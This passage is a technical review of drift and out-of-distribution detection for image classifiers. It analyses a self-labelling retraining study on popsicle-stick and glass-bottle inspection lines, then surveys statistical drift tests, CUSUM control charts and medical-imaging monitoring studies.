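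A result of 0.50 may be right for a classifier of everyday photographs. If the classifier still works on slightly blurred images, flagging them would only add false alarms. On the bottle line, the experts approved blurs only up to σ = 1, but the encoder learned to ignore blurs up to σ = 2 on images of about the same size. The detector might therefore accept bottle images blurred at σ = 1.5, even if the blur had hidden a crack. A builder should check which alterations a downloaded encoder was trained on, and how strong they were, before relying on it to detect poor focus.

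## Two production lines: what happened when the detector met real drift

After the simulations, Abbassi and colleagues ran their detector on images from two real production lines, one that prints logos and text on popsicle sticks and one that packs glass bottles. The classifier for each line had reached the engineering team's minimum validation F1 of 90%, so the team had installed it on site for testing. Both classifiers' performance then dropped sharply, and the team collected images from that period.

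| | Popsicle sticks | Glass bottles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images | 1,212 (700 good, 512 defective) | 1,195 (597 good, 598 defective) |
| Production images | 356 | 455 |
| F1 on validation images | 93.2% | 93.3% |
| F1 on production images | 45.7% | 76.6% |
| Wrong labels, validation | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| Wrong labels, production | 23.7% | 32.7% |

The classifier mislabelled a smaller share of the stick images than of the bottle images, even though its F1 was lower for the sticks, at 45.7%. F1 doesn't count correctly labelled negatives. If the figures refer to a single positive class, as is usual, about 10% of the stick images were correctly labelled positives and 66% were correctly labelled negatives, compared with about 54% and 14% of the bottle images. The sticks' lower F1 therefore partly reflects how rare the positive class was in that period.

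Two experts examined random samples of the images to find what had changed. The usual defects on the original sticks were pale prints, off-centre text and missing pieces of logo. In production, a slightly damaged ink dispenser began to smudge the prints, leaving ink where there should have been none. The classifier had not been trained on this defect. Most of the smudged images it still labelled correctly also had a familiar fault, such as off-centre text.

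The bottle line had the two problems described at the start, poor exposure and the open mark in the glass. The original defects were all broken necks or cracked bases, so the new mark differed from them in both shape and position. The classifier's labels for bottles with the mark were almost random.

### Two filters

The system uses a production image for retraining only if the image passes a confidence filter and then the embedding-based detector. The confidence filter applies temperature scaling, which divides the raw class scores by a constant T before the softmax. With two classes, a raw-score difference of 3 gives 95% confidence at T = 1 but 82% at T = 2. Abbassi and colleagues fit T to the validation images, then choose the lowest confidence threshold at which the accepted validation images reach an F1 of 95%.

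This gave thresholds of 0.79 for the sticks and 0.58 for the bottles. The predicted label in a two-class softmax always scores at least 0.5, so the bottle filter rejects only images whose two class scores are close. The low threshold is deliberate. It keeps more images for retraining and leaves the remaining errors for the second filter to remove.

The second filter is the isolation forest. Abbassi and colleagues tested it with the VAE's latent features, the pixel histogram, and the two joined. The table gives shares of all production images.

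| Line and filter | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Wrong, rejected | Right, rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sticks, confidence | 65.7% | 16.6% | 7.1% | 10.6% |
| Sticks, VAE | 18.6% | 3.4% | 20.3% | 57.7% |
| Sticks, histogram | 25.4% | 8.0% | 15.7% | 50.9% |
| Sticks, VAE and histogram | 57.7% | 13.4% | 10.3% | 18.6% |
| Sticks, confidence, then VAE and histogram | 50.3% | 8.9% | 14.9% | 26.0% |
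| Bottles, confidence | 65.5% | 30.5% | 2.2% | 1.8% |
| Bottles, VAE | 32.7% | 14.1% | 18.7% | 34.5% |
| Bottles, histogram | 13.0% | 16.5% | 16.3% | 54.3% |
| Bottles, VAE and histogram | 33.2% | 7.7% | 25.1% | 34.1% |
| Bottles, confidence, then VAE and histogram | 31.4% | 5.5% | 27.3% | 35.9% |

These shares are hard to compare across the two lines because the classifier made more errors on the bottles. More useful measures are the share of errors each filter rejects, the share of correct labels it rejects, and how many of the accepted labels are wrong.

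| Filter | Sticks: errors rejected | Sticks: correct labels rejected | Sticks: accepted labels that are wrong | Bottles: errors rejected | Bottles: correct labels rejected | Bottles: accepted labels that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 24% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Confidence | 30% | 14% | 20% | 7% | 3% | 32% |
| VAE | 86% | 76% | 15% | 57% | 51% | 30% |
| Histogram | 66% | 67% | 24% | 50% | 81% | 56% |
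| VAE and histogram | 43% | 24% | 19% | 77% | 51% | 19% |
| Confidence, then VAE and histogram | 63% | 34% | 15% | 83% | 53% | 15% |

A filter that rejected images at random would reject equal shares of errors and correct labels. The joint embedding does better than that on both lines. On the sticks, it rejects 43% of the errors and 24% of the correct labels. The classifier mislabelled only about 84 stick images, so the 43% could easily be 10 points too high or too low, but the gap between the two rates is too large to be plausibly due to chance if the images are independent. (Consecutive frames from one bad period may not be.)

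### What the histogram caught

The histogram alone was useless for finding the classifier's errors on the sticks and harmful on the bottles. It rejected 81% of the correctly labelled bottles but only half of the mislabelled ones, so more than half of the labels it accepted were wrong. The histogram may have worked as designed, catching changes in light but not small marks. The classifier may have labelled many of the badly exposed bottles correctly, but it was guessing on those with the open mark. A filter that rejects the bright bottles and accepts the marked ones would produce figures like these. This explanation is speculative because there is no record of which images had which problem.

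The joint embedding seems to have avoided the problem. Abbassi and colleagues report that it discarded most of the bottles with the open mark and kept images with altered brightness for retraining. They give no count, but this is the best evidence that the detector can catch a defect unlike any of the simulated shifts.

They conclude that the two embeddings complement each other, but they compared them at different overall rejection rates. On the sticks, the forest rejected 78% of all images with the VAE alone and 67% with the histogram alone, but only 29% with both. At a comparable threshold, a forest that picks columns at random from both parts would normally reject a share between those two. Tuning on simulated images probably produced a different contamination setting for each embedding, so some of the joint embedding's apparent advantage in keeping good images may come from a looser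 threshold. Comparing all three at the same overall rejection rate would settle this.

They also took the low rejection rate on the sticks as a sign that the production data had not shifted much. But the experts found a new defect there, and it seems at least as likely that the embedding responded weakly to smudged ink. The forest accepted more than half of the images that the classifier got wrong, and a detector's low rejection rate is poor evidence that the data has not changed.

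### The filters in sequence

The confidence filter and the forest catch largely different errors. Of the mislabelled sticks that pass the confidence filter, the forest rejects 46%, about the same as its 43% on all mislabelled sticks. On the bottles, the figures are 82% and 77%. If the two filters mostly caught the same errors, the forest would reject a much smaller share of those that pass the confidence filter.

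Using both filters leaves about 211 stick images, 32 with wrong labels, and about 168 bottle images, 25 with wrong labels. About 15% of the accepted labels on each line are therefore wrong, down from 24% for unfiltered sticks and 33% for unfiltered bottles. This is still more than twice the error rate on the validation images.

The filters keep 37% of the erroneous self-labeled images on the sticks and 17% on the bottles. The paper's abstract states that "less than 9% of erroneous self-labeled data are retained" after filtering, which could easily be read as meaning that more than 91% of the errors are removed. But the 9% is the retained errors as a share of all production images (8.9% for the sticks and 5.5% for the bottles), including the images the filters threw away. The results section gives the figure that matters for retraining, which is almost 15%.

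The filters also discard a third of the correctly labelled sticks and more than half of the correctly labelled bottles. Abbassi and colleagues defend this because even correctly labelled images, they argue, can damage the classifier if they are too unlike the original ones. The worry is reasonable, but they don't test it separately.

### Retraining on what was left

The retraining starts from the current classifier and uses the accepted production images with the classifier's own labels. It runs for at most 50 passes through the data, compared with 200 in the original training, to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from old data while learning from new data. For comparison, Abbassi and colleagues also retrained each classifier on all the production images, again using that classifier's labels.

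| | Sticks, validation F1 | Sticks, production F1 | Bottles, validation F1 | Bottles, production F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before retraining | 93.2% | 45.7% | 93.3% | 76.6% |
| Retrained on everything | 91.7% | 48.8% | 80.2% | 71.4% |
| Retrained on accepted images | 88.0% | 59.7% | 93.8% | 79.1% |

The bottle results are the strongest evidence for filtering. Retraining on everything, with a third of the labels wrong, lowered the classifier's score by 13 points on the original images and 5 on the production images. Retraining on the filtered images avoided these losses but raised the production score by only 2.5 points. The half-point gain in validation amounts to about one image if the team held out a fifth of the bottle images, as it did with the sticks.

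On the sticks, filtering brought a much larger gain in production, 14 points, but the F1 on the original images fell by 5. According to the abstract, production results improved by "up to 14%" "without compromising" results on the original validation data. No single classifier achieved both, because the bottle classifier kept its validation performance but gained little in production. At 88.0%, the retrained stick classifier would also have failed the team's 90% requirement for a trial.

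Abbassi and colleagues still recommend deploying the retrained classifier, because future sticks will probably look like the recent ones, and they advise alerting the maintenance team to the underlying fault. These recommendations conflict somewhat, because repairing the ink dispenser should make the prints look like the original ones again, and the old classifier was better on those. When drift comes from a broken part, the alarm is probably more useful than the retraining.

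Abbassi and colleagues also acknowledge that even repeated cycles of self-labelling would not teach the classifier to recognise new defects that look different from the old ones.

The retraining results don't show how much the embedding contributed, because no run used the confidence filter alone or a random subset of the same size. The filtered bottle set had about 134 training images and the full set 364, so the classifier trained on the full set could go through more than twice as many updates in the same number of passes. Some of its greater forgetting may come from those extra updates. The production F1 also covers the whole production set, including images the classifier had just trained on.

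A run with correct labels would have been useful too. At ten seconds an image, one person could label all 455 bottles in about 76 minutes. If correct labels worked much better than self-labelling, a factory might prefer to pay someone to do this.

### What the two lines cannot show

The biggest gap is that the forest's false alarm rate in normal production is unknown. The team collected both production sets because the classifiers were failing, so neither set covers an ordinary day. The forest rejected 51% of the correctly labelled bottles, but many of their images were presumably badly exposed, and a detector is supposed to flag such images. On a line where nothing has changed, it might reject 5% of the bottles or 35%. The original validation images could have given a first estimate, but Abbassi and colleagues report the confidence filter's results on them and not the forest's.

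Choosing bad periods also makes the filters look more useful than they would be on average, because there are many errors to remove when a third of the labels are wrong. On the validation images, 6% are wrong, and at that rate a filter that discards half of the good data to catch most of the errors may not be worth running.

The records don't show which images had drifted, so nobody can compute a detection rate for drift itself. The four shares are based only on whether labels were right or wrong.

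Abbassi and colleagues ran no other detector on these images. A stricter confidence threshold would have been the simplest alternative to test. On the sticks, 40% of the images that the confidence filter rejected were errors, compared with 36% for the forest with the joint embedding. On the bottles, the figures were 55% and 42%, although the first rests on only about 18 rejected images. The confidence filter may have been more precise only because it rejected fewer images, which a comparison at equal rejection rates could test. An OC-SVM, a nearest-neighbour score or a pretrained encoder would also have been easy to add.

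Outsiders can't run these comparisons because the images belong to industrial partners and confidentiality agreements prevent their release. *Towards Reliable and Trustworthy Pipelines for MLOps and LLMOps* (Abbassi, 2025), a master's thesis, repeats the study with the same results and lists the paper as submitted to an Elsevier journal. Abbassi names the lack of a comparison with other drift methods as a limitation and adds that the thresholds had to be tuned by hand, which may not scale to other environments.

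### Evidence from other inspection systems

The most similar earlier detector, from *Supervising The Supervisor* (Banf and Steinhagen, 2022), fits an isolation forest to the last hidden layer of a defect classifier. It is mainly meant to catch new defects that the classifier labels as sound, so the forest trains only on images of sound products and checks only images that the classifier labels as sound. Narrowing the task this way makes sense when a missed defect is worse than a false alarm.

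The test used public photographs of six kinds of defect in rolled steel. The collection has no pictures of sound steel, so one kind of defect stood in for it, a second was the known defect, and the other four were new. In five such experiments, the classifier passed between 36% and 82% of the new defects as sound. The forest flagged between 77% and 100% of those mistakes, with an average of 95%. It typically did poorly with 8 features instead of 1,024, so smaller embeddings are not always better.

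These results are much better than those on the sticks and bottles, but telling two kinds of steel defect apart is easier than noticing a faint smudge on a good print. The false alarm rate is again missing. The threshold was 3.5 median absolute deviations from the median training score (the median absolute deviation is the typical distance of a score from the median). If the scores followed a bell curve, about 1% of the training images would lie above it. In all five experiments, however, the scores of new "sound" images were distributed differently from those of the training images, according to a statistical test, so the false alarm rate on new images could well be higher.

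Recent industrial papers suggest that this missing number matters. *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection* (2026) warns that a model that detects defects well may still raise too many false alarms on defect-free circuit boards once their appearance changes. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) notes that too many false rejects slow production and reduce operators' confidence. It also cites a second-stage filter that raised an anomaly detector's F1 from 46% to 78%, but cautions that an overly aggressive filter can suppress real defects.

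Real drift may also be milder than the two chosen periods suggest. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) tested three systems that detect defects directly. Simulated noise, blur, colour changes and distortion cut their average AUROCs from about 0.91 to 0.74, 0.65 and 0.49. On another dataset, where photographers had actually changed the lighting, background and camera angle, the AUROCs fell by only 2 to 4 points. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that a harsh simulation can exaggerate the effect of changing a lamp.

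Drift is often slower, too. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) describes factories where the look of normal products changes gradually as tools wear, seasons alter the light and new batches of material arrive. A forest fitted once to the original images would probably flag more and more good products. Refitting it to recent images would reduce these false alarms, but the forest might then treat the early signs of a fault as normal. Abbassi and colleagues describe updating the classifier but not the forest, and two short periods can't show how the detector would perform over time.

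Barberena, Saiz and Barandiaran (2025) avoid using the classifier's own labels. In *Handling Drift in Industrial Defect Detection Through MMD-Based Domain Adaptation*, they train a defect detector so that its features for the original and the drifted images have similar distributions. This requires no labels for the drifted images, so wrong labels for those images can't affect the training. But on the bottle line, this method might have made the features of the open marks more like those of sound glass.

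*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) relies on the quality engineer, who already knows which flagged products are defective. In its demonstration, one short review session cleared a false alarm on images the engineer had not reviewed, while real defects stayed flagged. The paper motivates this approach by claiming that a detector with an AUROC of 99.6% would misclassify 200 of 50,000 images a day. That calculation is mistaken because AUROC is not accuracy and doesn't determine the number of errors.

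Some evidence supports keeping a confidence filter in the system. In tests on images of friction stir welds under drift, *Handling data drift in deep learning-based quality monitoring* (2025) found that a classifier's failures were easier to predict when it was well calibrated. Calibration wasn't enough to fix the bottle line, but Abbassi and colleagues tried only one calibration method and one very low threshold.

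Reports from working factories still give little information on error rates. *VMLC* (Mascha, 2023), written from the car-lamp maker Osram Automotive, names unreliable predictions on unfamiliar data as a major obstacle to deploying image classifiers. *Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* (2025) describes software that its developers delivered to a chip production workflow. The software marks suspected defects in microscope images and suggests a class with a confidence score, and an engineer decides what to do. The paper's account of the deployment covers speed and workflow. It claims the software is robust to process shifts but gives no false alarm rate.

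## Raising an alarm about a stream of images: studies on medical and other data

A drift too small to detect in any single image can be obvious across a few hundred. Suppose a fading lamp raises the average OOD score by 0.2 standard deviations. A random drifted image then scores higher than a random normal one only 56% of the time, barely above chance. But the average of 400 independent scores has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations, so the same drift moves that average by four standard errors.

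A subgroup shift changes how often certain kinds of images appear, without making any single image unusual. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) gives the example of an eye-screening program that developers validate on patients from many hospitals and then sell to a clinic with poorer cameras. About 40% of the paper's training images had the lowest quality grade that doctors could still interpret. A detector for single images should accept each of these, but ten images drawn at random from the training set would all have that grade only about once in 10,000 times.

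According to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024), an outlier casts doubt on one prediction, while drift calls for action on the model itself, such as retraining it or taking it out of use.

### Comparing a new batch with the old images

Most of the studies below follow a design from *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018). Each image is reduced to a short vector, and a statistical test then checks whether the old and new vectors could come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* tried three main kinds of test.

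The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on one column at a time. For every value, it compares the share of old images at or below that value with the share of new ones, and takes the largest gap. Suppose the old scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the new ones are 3, 4, 5 and 6. Half of the old scores and none of the new ones are at most 2, and no other value gives a wider gap, so the statistic is 0.5. With many columns, some gap will be large by chance, so the Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of columns. For the 94 columns of the bottle embedding, the test raises an alarm only if at least one column has a p-value below 0.0005.

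Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the columns at once. Using a kernel K like the one in the OC-SVM, it computes

MMD² = average K(old, old′) + average K(new, new′) − 2 × average K(old, new)

If the two groups have the same distribution, images are as similar across groups as within them, and the result is close to zero. To get a p-value, the program shuffles the images between the groups many times and counts how often the shuffled result is at least as large as the real one.

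The third approach trains a classifier to tell old images from new ones, then tests it on images held out from both sets. Without drift, the classifier can only guess, and guessing would get at least 61 of 100 held-out images right less than 2% of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts in MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 using noise, rotation, zoom, missing classes and other changes. The table gives the share of these shifts that each method detected.

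| Method | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KS tests on the image classifier's softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier telling old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The averages combine very different results. With 100 images, the KS tests caught 70% of strong rotations, shifts and zooms but only 7% of cases where images of one class were missing. With 1,000 images, the detection rate was 84% when the change affected every image and 54% when it affected one in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when few images are affected, since a few strange images barely change a batch statistic.

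A statistically significant difference can also be trivial. The test detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. Rabanser and colleagues judged this shift harmless using a check that, unlike the test, needs labels. Someone labels the images that the old-or-new classifier is most confident are new, then compares those labels with the image classifier's answers.

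### Subgroup shifts in retinal images

Koch and colleagues tested the same three ideas on 130,486 retinal photographs from a Californian screening programme. They first trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the eye's blood vessels. Its sensitivity to cases that need a specialist ranged from 50% to 79% across ethnic groups, though the lowest figure is unreliable because it comes from a group with only 261 test images, most of them presumably healthy. A change in who visits the clinic could therefore change how many cases the network misses.

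Koch and colleagues used real photographs but created the shifts by selecting which patients to include in the new batch, for example only those with other eye diseases or only women. They set each test to a 5% false alarm rate and repeated it on many random batches. The table gives detection rates for the old-or-new classifier and for MMD with a trained kernel, each trained on 1,000 old and 1,000 new images.

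| New batch contains only | Test | 10 images | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with other eye diseases | Classifier | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Trained MMD | 11% | 26% | 40% | 79% | 100% |
| One ethnic group | Classifier | 39% | 72% | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| | Trained MMD | 11% | 34% | 35% | 70% | 100% |
| Images of lower quality | Classifier | 14% | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
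| | Trained MMD | 8% | 12% | 15% | 15% | 42% |
| Women | Classifier | 6% | 4% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| | Trained MMD | 8% | 9% | 12% | 14% | 18% |

KS tests on the grading network's outputs did as well as the classifier at detecting a shift to other eye diseases, with perfect detection from 100 images, but were weaker on most other shifts. They can detect only changes that affect the network's outputs.

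Experts cannot see a patient's sex in a retinal photograph, and the classifier detected a shift in sex no more often than it raised false alarms until it had 30,000 training images. It then detected an all-female batch of 500 in 79% of trials. Shifts toward a small ethnic group were easier to detect than a shift toward Latin American patients, who already made up most of the data. The classifier needed 2,000 training images to detect the Latin American shift almost every time, and the other two tests did not detect it. Images too poor to interpret, which were absent from the old data, were easier to detect. About 50 were enough for the classifier and the KS tests, and 200 for the trained MMD.

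A clinic would wait longer than the batch sizes in the table suggest, because the old-or-new classifier and the trained MMD first need new images to learn from. A clinic that takes 50 photographs a day would spend 20 days collecting 1,000 for training before it could test a batch of 100. The KS tests avoid this wait. The need for training images probably also explains why the classifier was the best test here but did so badly in the earlier study, where it had to learn from half of the small batch it was testing.

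If the clinic recorded a quality grade for each photograph, ten images would be enough to reveal the drop in quality. The tests need hundreds because they use only the pixels, but they can also detect changes that nobody thought to record.

### Control charts

A batch test evaluates a single batch, but a camera or scanner delivers images every day. Statistical process control, which factories have used for decades, tracks a measurement over time. Its simplest chart raises an alarm when a day's average lies more than three standard deviations from its usual value (the 3σ rule). Because this chart uses only the current day's average, it reacts slowly to small, lasting changes.

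The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − μ₀ − k)

Here x_i is the day's average OOD score, μ₀ is its normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when it exceeds a limit h. Common choices are k = σ/2 and h = 4σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the daily average on normal days. A mirror-image sum tracks decreases in the daily average.

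Suppose the daily averages over a week are 0.3, −0.4, 1.2, 1.6, 0.9, 1.8 and 1.4 standard deviations above normal. With k = 0.5, the sums are 0, 0, 0.7, 1.8, 2.2, 3.5 and 4.4. The alarm goes off on the seventh day, although no daily average came near the 3σ limit.

According to standard tables for independent, normally distributed averages, a two-sided CUSUM chart with these settings gives a false alarm about every 168 days and detects a lasting shift of one standard deviation after about 8 days. The 3σ chart gives a false alarm every 370 days but takes about 44 days to detect the same shift.

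### Radiology images in simulated streams

Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), at the US Food and Drug Administration and two universities, applied both charts to medical images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*. They computed features with an autoencoder or one of two supervised networks. One supervised network was trained in the ordinary way and the other by contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together. They scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance from the average training image or its cosine similarity to it. They first applied the 3σ rule to single images. The table compares their best combination for each task with Deep SVDD.

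| Normal images against foreign ones | Foreign images flagged | Normal images flagged | Deep SVDD, foreign flagged | Deep SVDD, normal flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CT slices across the body, against slices in other directions | 98.5% | 11.6% | 87.2% | 7.6% |
| Adult chest X-rays, against other kinds of scan | 98.4% | 0.9% | 90.7% | 3.8% |
| Adult chest X-rays, against children's | 85.4% | 14.9% | 68.5% | 16.6% |

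The 3σ rule would flag about 0.3% of normal images if the scores followed a bell curve, but it flagged up to 15%, which is a good reason to set thresholds on held-out images instead. The comparison on CT slices also puts Deep SVDD at a disadvantage, because the network that performed best had trained on labelled examples of the foreign slices. The autoencoder, the method most similar to the VAE used on the bottle line, detected 91% of the other kinds of scan but at most 1.4% of the wrongly oriented CT slices.

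The detector may not have been responding to the children's age. Their X-rays came from a different collection, and when Zamzmi and colleagues tested the detector on X-rays from a Spanish hospital, it flagged 85% of those too. They caution that differences in equipment or location could also cause such an alarm.

The streams were constructed from real images, with 100 images a day for 60 days. At most 1% were foreign in the first month, and between 2% and 5% in the second. The CUSUM chart detected the increase on the day it began when the foreign images were other kinds of scan, and two days later when they were the wrong CT slices. The 3σ chart on daily averages flagged the CT stream on day 34, then mostly stayed within its limits. In the stream with children's X-rays, the CUSUM chart reacted within a day of the change, but it had also raised false alarms beforehand. The 30 days before the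 change are too few to measure a false alarm rate that should be about one in 168 days.

These streams also lacked the kind of drift that charts suit best, a slight change in every image, which would better test their ability to combine weak evidence. Each stream contained a few very different images among many normal ones, and for the other kinds of scan, the single-image rule already found nearly all of the very different images.

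Checking single images makes sense when the error is a wrong view. In *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on frontal chest X-rays. In a GAN, one network (the generator) learns to produce images that another can't tell from real ones. For each new X-ray, the program searches for the closest image the generator can make and compares the two with a KS test. At the best setting, it identified side views with 97.5% accuracy, catching 95% of them without a false alarm. A histogram method reached 73.5%.

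That result depends on one setting, the reconstruction error at which the search stops. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 97.5% when Karimi and colleagues lowered it from 0.20 to 0.15, so a value chosen on one hospital's images might do worse on another's. The KS test's p-value also doesn't give the true false alarm rate here, because neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

### A chart that checks predictions against outcomes

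Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, follow the classifier's mistakes directly. A classifier is calibrated if, among the images to which it gives a 90% probability of showing a vehicle, 90% do show one. Their CUSUM chart compares this hypothesis with a specific alternative, for example that the true probabilities are less extreme than the stated ones:

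S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + W_t)

W_t is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of the actual outcome under the alternative divided by its probability if the classifier is calibrated. With the setting used, a stated 90% probability that an image shows a vehicle corresponds to 75% under the alternative. If the image shows a vehicle, W_t is ln(0.75/0.90), or −0.18. If it doesn't, W_t is ln(0.25/0.10), or 0.92. The sum therefore tends to rise once more than about 17% of these predictions are wrong.

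Franck and colleagues trained a network to separate vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10 and calibrated its probabilities, leaving birds and airplanes out of both steps. Birds and airplanes made up half of the stream from image 3,501 onward. The chart, whose limits allow about one false alarm per 100,000 images, raised its first alarm at image 3,533. But two of the four alternatives they tried never raised an alarm, so the user needs some idea of how calibration might fail or has to run several charts.

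This chart can detect concept drift, which no method that uses images alone can do, but it needs a true label for every image it counts.

### Chest X-rays across the start of COVID-19

Two studies tested drift detection on hospital records that spanned a real change. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Ontario. The study combined autoencoder features with the outputs of a classifier for 14 findings, then used MMD to compare samples of 500 images, each from a 30-day period, with samples from an earlier period.

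The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed. But Kore and colleagues did not correct for repeated testing, and a monthly test at the 5% level would give a false alarm about every 20 months even if nothing changed.

Kore and colleagues also constructed shifts by adding patients of one type to samples of 4,000 images. Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, while for patients over 65 it took 30%. They couldn't explain the difference. Adding 40% more male patients triggered the alarm with 4,000 images, but no amount they tried did so with 500. A large hospital might collect 4,000 X-rays in days, while a small one might take months.

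In *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024) replayed all 90,581 chest X-ray studies that Massachusetts General Hospital made between July 2019 and June 2021. Their drift score combines changes in the images' embeddings, the classifier's outputs and the accompanying records, such as patient data. They computed it over a 30-day window that moved forward one day at a time, comparing each window with data from October to December 2019.

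The score jumped in the spring of 2020 and stayed high. If drift is dated from the state of emergency on March 10, the system missed 27 of 479 drifted windows and raised no false alarms in the 234 earlier ones. The misses were all at the start, so the alarm came 27 days after the declaration, when new images nearly filled the window.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems. Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 days, so the 234 windows amount to only about eight separate months. At most about 70 windows can come from after the reference period, because it ended only 69 days before the declaration. The rest extend back through the reference months to the summer of 2019.

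The choice of reference also affects what happens after an alarm. With Merkow's fixed reference, the alarm stayed on for more than a year and could hardly have signalled a second problem in that time. The moving comparison at Trillium resets as newer images become the reference, but it could miss a slow drift that changes little from one period to the next.

At Massachusetts General, the classifier's performance did change, though not always for the worse. Merkow and colleagues measured how often its AUROC for each finding stayed within three standard deviations of the reference average. For an enlarged heart, it stayed within that range in 71% of windows below the alarm limit but only 5% of those above it, and performance dropped. For lung opacity, the share fell from 83% to 10%, but performance improved. For a collapsed lung, it stayed at 100%. An average over findings, like the one at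 Trillium, can hide such opposite changes. In both studies, software extracted the labels from radiology reports, so some of the measured changes could reflect how doctors wrote during the pandemic.

### Alarms without any effect on the classifier

An embedding-based alarm can correctly detect a change that has no effect on the classifier's predictions. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested two chest X-ray classifiers whose last layer computes its outputs as weighted sums of 1,024 features. They changed the features only in directions that leave all the sums the same, so no prediction could change. MMD on the main components of the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while MMD on the classifiers' raw outputs for five findings never did.

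They then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise and rotation, and tested batches of 200. The feature-based test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output-based test in 52%. On unaltered images, the alarm rate for both tests stayed near the intended 5%.

The output signals were better than the feature signals at predicting rises in the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities). For unseen types of alteration, the shift in the average output probability predicted these rises with less than half the error of a guess based on other alterations. The feature signals did no better than that guess. However, a feature signal best predicted losses in AUROC, so Badea and colleagues don't recommend a single monitor for all purposes.

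### Labels and live use

Except for the calibration chart, the methods here can raise an alarm without labels for the new images, but they still need labels to establish whether the classifier has got worse. Rabanser and colleagues found that this took a hundred to a thousand times fewer labels than there were images in the batch, so an unlabelled alarm is a useful trigger for labelling a small sample and checking the classifier on it.

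A system built for wildlife cameras can run part of that audit automatically. *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models* (Rastikerdar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti, where the shifts are real. A classifier's accuracy fell by 12 to 60 percentage points at three new sites, and by 9 to 29 points over time at each site. The system monitors changes in the background and in the mix of predicted species. After an alarm, it pastes stored cut-outs of known animals onto recent backgrounds and measures the classifier's accuracy on these pictures, whose labels are known. It retrains only if accuracy has dropped. This took half as many rounds of retraining as a fixed schedule, with accuracy up to 1.5% higher. But the check can't reveal a species missing from the stored cut-outs, just as pasting known defects onto new backgrounds wouldn't reveal an open mark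 in glass.

Evidence from monitors in live use is very scarce. The two hospital studies ran their monitors on archived images, after the pandemic's start date was known, so no radiologist had to decide whether to trust an alarm. Both studies also cover only the pandemic, a far larger change than a scanner update or a gradual shift in a clinic's patients. Dombrowski and colleagues report that drift detection is little used in medical imaging. Koch and colleagues recommend trying their tests on a manufacturer's records of past shifts before deploying them.

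## Are flagged images the ones the classifier gets wrong?

Most of the detectors described so far are designed to find images from a different source, but the owner of a classifier usually wants to find images it labels incorrectly. The two aims overlap because classifiers make more mistakes on unfamiliar images, but a detector can do well at one and badly at the other. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that labels 94% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Brightening the photographs by a factor of 2 cuts its accuracy to 80%, and by a factor of 4 to 38%. The paper gives examples of both correct and incorrect labels on familiar and unfamiliar images.

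| | Label right | Label wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled a cat | An ordinary photograph of a frog, mislabelled |
| Out-of-distribution | The cat at four times the brightness, still labelled a cat | A brightened photograph of a dog, labelled a plane |

A detector should flag the bottom row if it is meant to find foreign images, and the right-hand column if it is meant to find the classifier's mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that a detector identifies foreign images perfectly but the classifier is as accurate on them as on ordinary images.

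| | Label right | Label wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary images, all accepted | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Foreign images, all flagged | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The detector's AUROC for recognising foreign images is 1. Its AUROC for recognising mistakes is 0.5, because it flags 10% of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. If the classifier mislabelled 40 of the foreign images instead of 10, the AUROC for mistakes would rise only to 0.62, and 90 of the 130 mistakes would still go unflagged.

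### A perfect detector of foreign images

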